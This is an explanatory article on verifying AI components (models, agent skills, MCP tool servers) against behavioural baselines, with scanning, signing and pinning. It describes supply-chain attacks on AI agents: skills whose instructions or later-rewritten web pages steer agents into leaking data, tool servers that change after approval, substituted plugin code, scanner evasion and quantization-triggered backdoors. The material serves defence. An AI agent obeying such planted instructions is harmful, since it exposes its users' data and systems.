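# Attestation of AI components against a trusted behavioural baseline

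## What behavioural attestation checks

Developers usually build AI systems from components that others supply, such as a language model from one company, tools run by another, and code and instructions written by strangers. Behavioural attestation checks whether a component still behaves as it did when its user accepted it. At registration, when an organisation examines a component and admits it for use, a checker gives the component a set of test inputs, called probes, and records its responses as the behavioural baseline. At a later re-check, the checker repeats the probes and compares the new responses with the baseline.

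Attestation is signed or otherwise checkable evidence about a component's state or behaviour, given to someone who must decide whether to trust the component. Established forms mostly concern state, such as which file, version or chip is in use. Evidence about behaviour is harder to produce, and users want it largely because of who controls the component after they have approved it.

### Four kinds of component

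A model is the trained network that produces text, images or decisions. Some suppliers publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and the user hosts a copy. Others keep the model on their own machines and sell access, so the user sees only its outputs, and the supplier can replace or reconfigure the model at any time.

Code packages are the oldest of the four. A developer downloads one from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript, and runs it locally. The maintainer can publish a new version at any time, and many installations fetch new versions automatically.

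A skill is a folder that an AI agent loads to perform a task. Agent Skills, the format's website, specifies a file of instructions with a name and a description, and the author may add scripts and reference material. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format in October 2025, and it became an open standard that December. The folder sits on the user's disk, so its author can normally change what the skill does only through an update, unless the instructions send the agent to a web page that the author controls.

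Tool servers are programs that offer functions to an agent, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, describes how it works. When an application connects to a server, the server registers its tools with free-text descriptions, which the language model reads to choose a tool. The server may run on the user's machine or on the supplier's. The protocol does not require a server to prove its identity cryptographically, and the application trusts a server based on its web address or local path.

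Where a component runs matters more than what kind it is. A copy on the user's disk stays the same until someone writes to the disk, but an operator can change a hosted component at any time, and the user may see no sign of the change.

### Change after approval

For example, a supplier might publish the code for a weather tool server as a package and also host a running copy, and customers may use either. On Monday a company examines the server, finds that it takes a city name and returns a forecast, and approves it for use by the company's AI agent. On Friday the server begins sending user data to an unrelated address, but its name and description have not changed and its forecasts are still correct.

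This is a post-approval change. The MCP literature calls the malicious kind a "rug pull". Securelist, a security publication, explains the term as a fraud in which the seller builds trust in a product and then disappears. Shen and colleagues list it separately in their catalogue.

According to Koi, a security company that sells protection against such packages, an npm package called postmark-mcp worked normally for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied the developer on every email an agent sent through the tool. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, confirms the version and the method. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that a fifth of these were in active use, and so guessed that about 300 organisations were affected. A behavioural check would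 have found nothing wrong until the sixteenth version, but a check on the publisher might have raised doubts on the first day, because the package had copied the name and code of an official library from the start.

Harmless change is much more common, which is part of the difficulty. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, surveyed all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had published more than one. In 40.6% of these, the meaning or destination of an entry had changed at least once while every identifier stayed the same. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts reworded descriptions, and 3,242 of the roughly 3,600 servers concerned had reworded theirs. More importantly, 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine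 migrations and does not call them malicious, but neither the registry nor a customer's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover. None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a definition of what a server's tools do, so the weather server's change on Friday would not appear there.

### Who attests, and to whom

The usual vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, an architecture document that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023 as informational rather than as an internet standard. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises that evidence, under some policy, against reference values from a supplier, often the manufacturer. The verifier then issues a result, which a relying party uses to make a decision. Typically, a laptop reports which firmware it has loaded, a verifier compares the report with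 the manufacturer's list, and a network switch lets the laptop in.

For the weather server, the reference values are Monday's baseline and the evidence is a log of Friday's responses. The verifier is the program that compares them, and the relying party is the company whose agent calls the server. One organisation can hold several roles, so a company that does its own testing would be verifier, relying party and supplier of reference values. The definitions can cover behaviour because evidence may include telemetry and because Birkholz and colleagues allow any comparison with reference values, whereas older terms such as "golden measurements" imply a test for equality.

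The role of attester fits behavioural testing less well. Birkholz and colleagues divide an attester into a target, which the evidence describes, and an attesting environment, which collects the facts. They place both inside one entity and require that the facts be collected in a way that prevents the target from falsifying the evidence. In a behavioural test of a hosted weather server, the target runs on the supplier's computer, while the test program runs on the checker's and receives only the server's replies. Nothing in that arrangement prevents the server from responding differently to a tester than to a customer.

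Results can reach a customer in two ways. In the architecture's passport model, a registry might test the weather server and issue a signed result, which the server then presents to every customer. In the background-check model, the customer receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier the customer trusts. A test result from Monday is poor evidence of how the server behaves on Friday, so a behavioural result needs a date and probably an expiry. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a verifier adds nothing to security if it only logs results that nobody reads; someone has to grant or withhold access based on them.

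### Same file, same running software, same behaviour

Evidence about a component can support three different claims. The first is that the stored file matches, byte for byte, the copy that the company approved. A checker establishes this by comparing hashes, which are short digests computed from the files' contents. The second is that the approved software is now running on the machine that answers requests. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that can sign a record of the software loaded in it, can supply evidence for this. The third, which matters most to users, is that the component behaves as it did before. None of these claims implies either of the others, as four possible Fridays for the weather server show.

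| What has happened by Friday | Stored file is the approved one | Approved software is running | Behaves as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier leaves the published package alone but hosts an altered copy that leaks data | Yes | No | No |
| The approved code reads its settings from a web address, and the supplier changes the settings so that the server leaks data | Yes | Yes | No |
| A harmless update replaces the package on disk, but the process that started on Monday is still running | No | Yes | Yes |
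| The supplier updates the package and restarts the server from a tidier version with the same functions | No | No | Yes |

In practice too, a component's behaviour can change while its code stays the same. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a tool server that looked harmless at first and later gave agents different instructions. Its code had not changed, so a file comparison would have found no difference.

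Passing a re-check also shows only that a component behaves as it did before, not that it behaves well. Confidence that it behaves well depends on how thoroughly it was examined when the baseline was recorded. If the weather server had already been leaking data on Monday and nobody had noticed, the leak would be part of the baseline and Friday's re-check would pass.

### Two proposals from 2004

Researchers noticed the gap between identity and behaviour long before AI agents existed. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) described it in *Semantic Remote Attestation*. In the trusted computing of their day, a chip in the computer held a private key, and each layer of software, from the start-up firmware upwards, checked and signed a hash of the next. A remote party received the whole chain, ending in a hash of the application. Haldar and colleagues objected that the chain establishes only which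 executable is running. The remote party still has to trust its behaviour, and a properly attested program may have bugs or act maliciously. Patches add to the problem because users apply them in any combination and order, so the number of legitimate versions grows rapidly and the list of approved hashes is always out of date.

Their remedy was a trusted virtual machine, a program that runs other programs and can observe or test them while they run. The remote party sends it checking code, and the virtual machine applies the code and returns attested results. They built two prototypes. In one, a simplified file-sharing network, the checking code inspected outgoing messages for forged network addresses and for offers of files that the machine did not have. The checks added almost no time, as 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without them.

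The other prototype served a volunteer project that searches for very large prime numbers. Its test suite timed a standard calculation on each volunteer's computer and measured the accuracy of the sine and cosine functions, so that the project could assign suitable work. This amounts to a set of probes with an attested result, although the baseline was a published standard for arithmetic rather than the computer's own past behaviour. The virtual machine and its libraries still needed hash-based attestation, and since the team had no trusted hardware, their chain of certificates began at the operating system.

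Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, presented in September of the same year, were more worried about markets and privacy. A content provider that can demand an exact configuration can shut out Linux, or any product it has not bothered to analyse. A routine patch can also lock users out of data that they had encrypted for the old configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a platform should attest a property P, for example that it strictly separates one process from another, in place of its configuration S₀. A trusted third party evaluates the configuration and issues a certificate

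cert(sk, S₀, P),

where sk is the third party's secret signing key. The platform then demonstrates that its measured configuration matches a valid certificate for P, and in some versions of the protocol it does so without revealing S₀. After a patch the new configuration needs a new certificate, but the demand for P stands unchanged.

The scheme works only if someone can establish that S₀ has P. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that determining such properties is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice, and their paper does not cover how to do it. A behavioural baseline avoids this problem because the checker only has to find out whether the weather server's responses have moved away from a recorded example, not prove a general property of the server.

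### From baseline to decision

Behavioural attestation of this sort follows a cycle of five steps.

1. Record under trusted conditions, meaning a setting in which the checker has reason to believe that the component is genuine and the recording accurate. On Monday the company might run the weather package on an isolated machine, request forecasts for forty cities and one that does not exist, and log the replies, the files that the server opens and the addresses that it contacts.
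2. Sign and store the record. The checker condenses the log into a behavioural fingerprint, a compact summary suitable for comparison, and signs it so that any later tampering shows.
3. Probe again, on a schedule or after an update, with the same inputs or equivalent ones.
4. Compare the new fingerprint with the stored one.
5. Decide whether to keep the component, suspend it, or approve the change and record a new baseline.

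Any difference from the baseline is drift, whether or not it is harmful. A weather component, for example, correctly reports different temperatures on Friday than on Monday, so a test for identical replies would raise an alarm every day. The checker therefore has to choose features that ought to stay fixed, such as the format of a reply or the list of contacted addresses, and decide how much variation to tolerate in the rest. A stricter threshold catches more real changes but also raises more false alarms.

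What the company logs can determine the result of the check. If the company runs the package on its own machine, Friday's log contains a second outgoing address, which reveals the leak. If it uses the hosted copy, it receives a correct forecast and sees none of the traffic that leaves the supplier's computers, so the weather server would pass its re-check.

Two other, more familiar defences are install-time scanning and output filtering. Install-time scanning inspects a component's files, code or description for signs of danger before anyone uses it. A scan of the weather server on Monday would have found no leak, because the supplier had not yet introduced one. Output filtering inspects outputs or proposed actions while the system runs and blocks any it classes as unacceptable. A filter might stop the agent from sending the weather server a password, but it could not stop a hosted server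 from passing on the location the server needs for the forecast.

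## Scanning a component before installation

Install-time scanning compares a component with general knowledge of dangerous software, so unlike behavioural attestation, it does not need a version of the component that someone already trusts. A scan can therefore reject a component that was malicious from its first version, whereas a re-check against that version would pass it. The best measurements of scanning concern skills, whose files anyone can download and inspect.

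### What a scanner reads

Suppose the weather supplier also publishes a weather skill. A thorough scanner reads the skill's metadata (its name, description and any permissions it requests), instructions, scripts and dependencies (other packages the agent must install first).

Instructions deserve as much attention as code because an agent acts on both. A sentence that tells the agent to post a password file to a web address does the same damage as a script that posts it. Most skills contain no script, which leaves a conventional malware scanner little to examine. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills for *Context Matters* and found scripts in 44.1% of those on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, and in 11.8% to 15.7% of those on three other platforms.

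*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the three scanners that ClawHub runs on each submitted skill. A static analyser searches the code and text for suspicious patterns, such as exposed passwords or untrusted download sources. VirusTotal passes the files to about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, combines rules with a language model to look for risky instructions and excessive permissions. ClawScan then weighs the three results with the skill's origin and metadata, and issues a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model to reach the verdict for 99.6% of the skills in the study. Koc and colleagues propose that the registry also sign the result, which would turn a scan into a form of attestation, but ClawHub had not yet introduced this.

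### From findings to a verdict

A rule-based scanner checks a component against a list of patterns and raises an alarm when one matches. It produces the same result each time, and a reviewer can see which line triggered the alarm. But the same action can be harmless in one skill and harmful in another. For example, a weather skill and a skill that steals passwords both need to contact the internet.

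A model-based scanner uses a language model to check the files for actions that don't fit the skill's advertised purpose. The model can flag a weather skill that opens saved passwords, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. However, its answer may vary from run to run, and it may accept a plausible explanation for something harmful.

Different scanners mostly flag different skills. Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills had triggered only one scanner, while 468 had triggered all three. Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware, while SkillSpector looks for instructions and permissions that could do harm, which a legitimate skill may also have. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan finally classified as malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector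 flagged 14. Of the 25,504 that ClawScan classified as suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 19,209. The final verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so these figures measure overlap and do not show which scanner was right.

### Comparing declared with actual capabilities

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) takes a more structured approach. Wu, Li and Liu work at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems. Their method, BIV, infers a skill's behaviour from its files, without running it, and checks that behaviour against the skill's own description, so it needs no earlier version for comparison.

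BIV uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as sending a web request, deleting a file or reading a credential (a password or access key). For a skill s, let D(s) be the set of capabilities that the metadata declare and A(s) the set found in the code and instructions. The comparison gives two sets of mismatches, which Wu and colleagues call deviations:

U(s) = A(s) \ D(s), the capabilities present but undeclared;

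O(s) = D(s) \ A(s), the capabilities declared but absent.

If the weather skill declares web requests and file writing, but its script makes web requests and reads a credential, then U (undeclared behaviour) contains credential reading and O (declared but unused behaviour) contains file writing. U is more worrying because O often consists of permissions left over from a copied template.

BIV fills in D by using a parser to read the structured fields and a language model to read the free text. It fills in A by using code analysers to read the scripts and a language model to read the instructions. The Python analyser also traces data through a program, for instance from a credential file through an encoding step to a network request. Such a chain can reveal theft even when each step looks ordinary on its own. The language models must support every claimed capability with a quotation, and BIV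 discards the claim if the quoted words do not appear in the skill. This check removed 5.7% of the claims.

Wu and colleagues applied BIV to 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found 250,706 deviations. They report that 80.0% of skills had at least one, counting by skill name and excluding deviations that their software could not classify. If each skill is counted separately and every deviation is included, the share is 91.0%. A registry that rejected every skill with a deviation would therefore reject most of its catalogue.

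The deviations were then classified as developer oversight or adversarial intent. Fifteen rules labelled 45.9% of the categorised deviations, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 assessed the rest, considering all of a skill's deviations together. Of the 163,754 deviations that received a label, 81.1% were attributed to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. The oversight group includes 8,004 ambiguous cases; without them, the split is 80.1% to 19.9%.

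Nobody checked these intent labels by hand. Two annotators reviewed 150 deviations, but only to judge whether the evidence showed that the skill had the claimed capability. Among the 122 cases that both could decide, the evidence supported the claim in 87.7% to 97.5%, depending on how one counts their disagreements. Some of the intent rules also seem likely to label harmless behaviour as malicious. One rule classes an undeclared credential combined with an outgoing connection as credential theft, although BIV does not record where the connection goes. A weather skill that sends its own access key to its own forecast service could be misclassified this way. The adversarial share is therefore probably too high, which would strengthen the conclusion that most mismatches come from poor documentation.

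To detect malicious skills, BIV gives its findings and the skill's files to a language model for a verdict. A fixed rule overrides a "safe" verdict if the findings include a sufficiently dangerous undeclared capability or combination of capabilities. One real presentation-editing skill contained hidden code that gave an outsider control of the computer. Two Claude models acting as judges called the skill safe, but the rule overrode their verdicts.

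Wu and colleagues tested the detector on 404 malicious and 502 benign skills. It flagged 92.8% of the malicious skills (its recall) and 11 of the benign ones (2.2%). Of the skills it flagged, 97.2% were malicious (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.949.

The labels behind this score vary in quality. Wu and colleagues made 360 of the malicious skills themselves by inserting attacks with two published methods, so they knew these skills were malicious. The other 44 were real skills from an existing list of 157 malicious ones. Only 56 of those were still available, and the team removed 12 after a test run and a reading of the files found nothing malicious. BIV caught 28 of the 44 real skills, or 64%. A rule-based scanner caught 17, and a single reading by the same language model caught 14. BIV is clearly better than either, but its headline score mostly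 reflects attacks that its developers generated. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, recall on the real skills rose to 86%, though 44 cases are too few to rank the models with confidence.

### Recall and false alarms

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared ten scanners in twelve configurations on a larger collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Of the malicious skills, 703 had appeared on public registries, and two researchers reviewed each one. Another 27 came from the scanners' own test suites. The team generated the remaining 3,214 by adding known kinds of attack to harmless skills. A coding agent ran each generated skill in an isolated container, and the team kept the skill only if system records showed the expected behaviour or a language model was at least 70% confident that the attack was real. Two reviewers examined 300 of the generated skills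 and disputed none of the labels.

| Scanner configuration | Method | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (LLM) | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 30.4% |
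| Cisco Skill Scanner (static) | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (static) | Rules | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor (static) | Rules | 18.6% | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 21.5% |

Adding a language model sharply raised recall for both Sentry and Cisco, but also raised false alarms, which matter more when malicious skills are rare. If one submission in a hundred were malicious, then among 10,000 submissions Sentry's full scanner would catch about 98 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 2,300 others, so roughly one alarm in 25 would be correct. VirusTotal would catch only 22 but wrongly flag about ten. The benign skills in the test were the most downloaded on ClawHub, so the rates might differ for obscure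 ones. A few of the alarms counted as false might also be correct, since the team relied on the registry's own screening to identify benign skills.

Attacks written only in instructions were harder for most scanners to find. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks placed in code and 74.8% of those placed in instructions. Cisco's static scanner caught 46.9% and 18.7%. Sentry's full scanner caught 97.6% of instruction attacks, though its weakness is false alarms. That result contradicts Guo and colleagues' own abstract, which says the strongest scanner "collapses" on instruction attacks.

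The ranking changes if only the 703 skills from public registries are counted. VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9%, because most of these skills delivered conventional malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. Guo and colleagues consider it misleading to judge scanners on such a narrow sample. That is a fair warning about future attacks, but their generated skills cover 108 kinds of attack about equally, which is no closer to what a registry receives. VirusTotal, which raised almost no false alarms, did very well on the attacks that people had actually published.

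False alarms are also a problem on live marketplaces. Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. For 2,887 flagged cases, they then checked whether the code and documentation of the surrounding software project explained the suspicious behaviour. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Many of the original alarms were probably false, but a consistent project is limited evidence that a skill is safe, because a malicious developer may control the whole project.

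### Harmless tests that passed

In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) also tested marketplaces by submitting their own weather tool server to three MCP directories: Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. The server's code simulated an attack without doing any harm, and its documentation said so. All three directories accepted the server without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The researchers removed it after the study.

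This tested the directories' review process more than malware detection. A scanner looking for harmful operations would have found none, so Glama's label was correct to that extent. But according to its documentation, the server simulated an attack, and none of the directories acted on that. The problem persisted in 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported that researchers at the security company OX Security had got a test payload into nine of 11 MCP registries.

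Users are unlikely to make up for weak review. Song and colleagues built a mock directory of 13 servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen chose at least one malicious server. The researchers then told participants that four servers were malicious, and only one person identified all four.

A scan before installation also can't detect later changes to a web page that the component relies on, as a case from June 2026 shows. AIR, a security company, published a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill sent the agent for set-up instructions to an outside website that AIR owned, which at first led to Stitch's genuine documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), every skill scanner that AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as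 safe. After people had installed it, AIR changed the web page, and agents that followed the new instructions ran a script that did nothing except send AIR the user's email address.

AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. No independent source has confirmed this, and AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time. The weakness does not depend on the count. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the skill contained no malicious code of its own, and that whoever controlled the outside page could rewrite it at any time after the scan.

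One of the verdicts, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), is still public. It gives the skill a pass and a risk level of "SAFE", with an analysis time of 12:26 PM on 23 April 2026. The scanner had detected the outside link, and it described the address as the vendor's domain and the download as a standard set-up procedure.

### What better scanning could fix

The scanner that checked AIR's skill mistook AIR's website for the tool vendor's. A better scanner could have checked who owned the site, and a warning about the link on 23 April would have been justified whatever the page said at the time. But even a scanner that followed the link and read the whole page would have found genuine documentation, because AIR had not yet written the instructions.

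Many of the other failures can also be reduced. Scanners can analyse instructions together with code, as the best performers in *MalSkillBench* already do, and use the surrounding project to dismiss false alarms. BIV misses some data flows between JavaScript files, which is a limit of its present analyser rather than of scanning in general. A directory can check the documentation that comes with a submission. Running a component in a sandbox before approval can expose behaviour that its files conceal, and comparing two versions in the sandbox can show what an update changed.

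Attackers will adapt to better tools too. The Hacker News reports that Trail of Bits, another security firm, got test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on Skills.sh a few weeks before AIR's test. Trail of Bits concluded that a scanner examines a fixed package, but an attacker can keep revising the package until it passes. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 likewise acknowledges in *Trust No Skill* that BIV is not robust against an adversary who has studied the method. Improvements make attacks harder, but recall measured on past attacks may overstate recall on future ones.

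The timing problem can be partly solved when a component consists of files. A verdict applies to the version scanned, so a registry has to scan each new version and make sure that users download the version it scanned. This is harder when a marketplace only links to files held elsewhere. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned software repositories that outsiders could have taken over, and marketplaces still linked to them for 121 skills. A new scan at each download would at least examine any files an outsider had substituted. Likewise, a scan of postmark-mcp's version 1.0.16 would have covered the line that copied users' emails, though the scanner would still have had to recognise the line as harmful.

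Even repeated scanning can miss changes to a hosted tool server, because the scanner cannot examine the program on the supplier's machine. It can examine the package the supplier publishes and the tool descriptions the server sends, but those descriptions may stay the same while the program changes. Limiting what the agent may send or run can reduce the damage from such a change.

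## Signing a component and pinning its identity

A behavioural baseline is useful only if the checker can tell which component it describes. If the company tests one copy of the weather skill on Monday and its agent loads a different copy on Friday, the shared name is little evidence that the two copies match, because anyone can reuse a name. Software distributors use hashes, signatures and pins to solve this problem for files. Hosted components are harder to identify, because the customer never receives the program.

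### Hashes, signatures and pins

A cryptographic hash function computes a short digest from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file that matches. Even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated digest. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

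A skill is a folder, so a checker hashes each file and lists the file names and digests in a manifest. If someone changes one byte of the weather skill's instructions, that file no longer matches its entry, and a manifest rebuilt from the new folder has a different digest. The check identifies which file changed but not whether the change matters. The new byte might correct a spelling mistake, or it might alter the web address to which the agent sends the user's location. In both cases, Monday's baseline describes the old version of the skill, so the company has to read the change or repeat the probes.

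A digest does not show who made the file, so the publisher signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. This works only if the customer has the right public key and the publisher keeps the private key secret. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, removes the need to guard a key for years. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and a public log records the signature. The log shows who signed the file, but not which registry delivered it.

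A signature also doesn't show that the file is safe. The developer of postmark-mcp, the package that began copying users' emails in version 1.0.16, could have signed that version as easily as the fifteen before it.

A company pins a component by recording the exact version or digest it approved and refusing anything else. An installation pinned to 1.0.15 would therefore have kept the harmless code. A digest is a stronger pin than a version number, because someone may be able to attach the same version number to different files. Pinning also delays security fixes, since it blocks every new version until someone approves it. The company can use that approval step to re-check the component, running its probes on the new version before it moves the pin.

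### Plugin4Shell

A pin works only if the software checks that what it installed matches the pin. *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026 by AIR, the security company behind the brand-landingpage test, reported that four major coding agents had omitted this check: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four install plugins (add-ons that can include skills) from marketplaces. A marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit, an exact snapshot of its source code identified by a 40-character hash. The agents requested the pinned commit but never confirmed that they had received it.

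Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install different code while the agent still reported the reviewed version. The attacker might be a dishonest author, a new owner or someone who had stolen the maintainer's password. The substituted code ran on the user's computer with all the agent's access, and the user did not have to click anything. A company that had reviewed the plugin, recorded a baseline and pinned the commit would have had an accurate record of the reviewed code while its agents ran the substituted code.

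Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that, as of 21 September, Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September, also found no sign of a Copilot fix. It found that the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 did not mention the change, so a user who read them would not have known that the update was urgent.

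AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and it advertised both as unaffected. Its figure of "millions" of vulnerable agents counts those exposed to the flaw, not those attacked. The evidence for the flaw goes beyond AIR's word, since OpenAI's public changelog for Codex lists a new check on the commits of installed plugins. AIR also argues that no marketplace could have fixed the flaw completely, because the agent itself turns the pin into installed code. That seems right, and it applies to any pin. The component has to be compared with its pin where it is installed, after it has arrived.

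### Signing model files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing models. The publisher hashes every file in the model's directory and signs the list of hashes, either with a long-lived key or through Sigstore. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue to this specification.

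Far fewer systems check the signatures. According to Kliukovkin, a contributor to KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of machines, KServe starts a model from ordinary cloud storage by running a set-up program that downloads whatever files are at the given address. Nothing checks them against an expected digest, so if an intruder replaces the files, KServe serves the replacements. Operators can add a separate verification tool, but they have to point it at each model themselves.

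Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's set-up program check models, because it handles every byte it downloads. An operator could pin a digest, require a signature from an approved publisher, or both. The choice matters for behavioural attestation because a digest admits only the model the company tested, while a signature rule admits anything the publisher signs, including future releases.

How much time an integrity check adds depends on when it runs. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argued that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow to repeat at every stage of a large model's life, because the largest models exceed a terabyte and each round of fine-tuning or compression needs a new signature. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards adds as much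 as 53%. Hashing during the download answers the objection only for that stage. The proposed check runs once, before the model starts, so another program with access to the same storage could still alter the files later.

Publishers also have to sign the files that accompany the weights. These usually include configuration files and a template that formats the user's messages into the text the model reads, and changing either can alter the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would stop the attack studied in that paper, but open model hubs rarely use such signatures.

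#### Compressed copies

Many people who run models at home or on office computers download a quantized copy instead of the files the developer signed. A quantized copy stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. It is usually made by a third party, who can sign it too. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this second signature proves who made the copy but not that it is a faithful conversion of the original. A dishonest converter could put an equally valid signature on a tampered copy.

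The sure way to check a quantized copy is to repeat the conversion and compare digests. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized copies, on the Hugging Face hub in August 2026. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler and machine settings that the converter used. These settings affect rounding, so two legitimate conversions of the same model can differ in their bytes, and a mismatch alone does not prove tampering.

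Despite the result of zero out of 198, better record-keeping would apparently make many copies checkable. Liu and Tsai attempted the conversion for four repositories anyway. Using the published details, they reproduced none of the files in the popular four-bit format they tried. Once they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision chosen for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors and five of eight on Arm processors. The maintainers of Debian, a Linux distribution, have worked on exact reproduction for a decade and can rebuild more than 96% of its packages to the same bytes.

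A successful match would not show how the converted model behaves. Someone can prepare weights that act normally at full precision but badly after an honest conversion to lower precision, and Liu and Tsai acknowledge that their method would pass such a model. Even a properly signed baseline from the original model therefore does not cover a quantized copy. A company that intends to run a quantized copy should record its baseline on that copy and store the copy's digest with the record.

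### Gates for model pipelines

Once a component has a digest, a publisher can sign other claims about it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that reads such claims before an organisation trains on, fine-tunes or deploys anything it has downloaded. Training claims cover how the model was made, including the data, code and software environment. Release claims cover what users need to know to use it safely, such as the file format, any embedded code, scan results and the permissions it needs. Each claim names the digest of the file it describes, so nobody can attach the claim to another file unnoticed.

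The gate verifies any signatures, checks the file format and scans for dangerous code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records the reasons. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, and the model's format can execute code when a program loads it. The gate quarantines the model and lists two remedies, repackaging it in a safe format or supplying the missing evidence. If the organisation has a sandbox, the gate can also load the model there and block it if the model starts unexpected processes or contacts outside addresses.

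A behavioural baseline could fit into this scheme with little change. One of the release claims already contains a summary of basic tests and a hash of the results, so a publisher could include a full behavioural record there and a customer could repeat the probes. The customer would still have to decide whether to trust the record, because a signature binds a claim to a file and a signer but doesn't make the claim true. Tan and colleagues also accept that static checks can miss a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off.

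The proposal is a position paper with an evaluation plan but no results yet. Its planned measure of coverage is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. This could overstate how well the gate detects attacks, because on a hub where few models are signed, nearly all models would trigger a rule against unsigned models, whether harmful or not. The planned count of false alarms on clean models will probably be more informative.

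### What a hosted server can change unseen

The checks described so far need the component's files, but a customer of the hosted weather server can hash only its tool definitions, which give each tool's name, description and input format. If the supplier rewrites the server to pass every user's location to an advertiser, the definitions and their digest can stay the same. The server's web certificate also remains valid, because the same supplier still controls the address.

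The customer can at least detect a change in the definitions and find out who vouches for the server. MCP has no mechanism for either, but two proposed extensions try to add them.

### ETDI: signed tool definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed that the provider sign each tool definition, including a version number and the permissions that the tool requires. The client, the part of the user's application that talks to the server, verifies the signature and asks the user to approve the tool. It then stores the approved version and a hash of the definition. When the client receives the definition again, the outcome depends on what has changed:

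- If the version and the hash are the same, the approval stands.
- If the version is the same but the hash differs, the client logs possible tampering and asks the user again.
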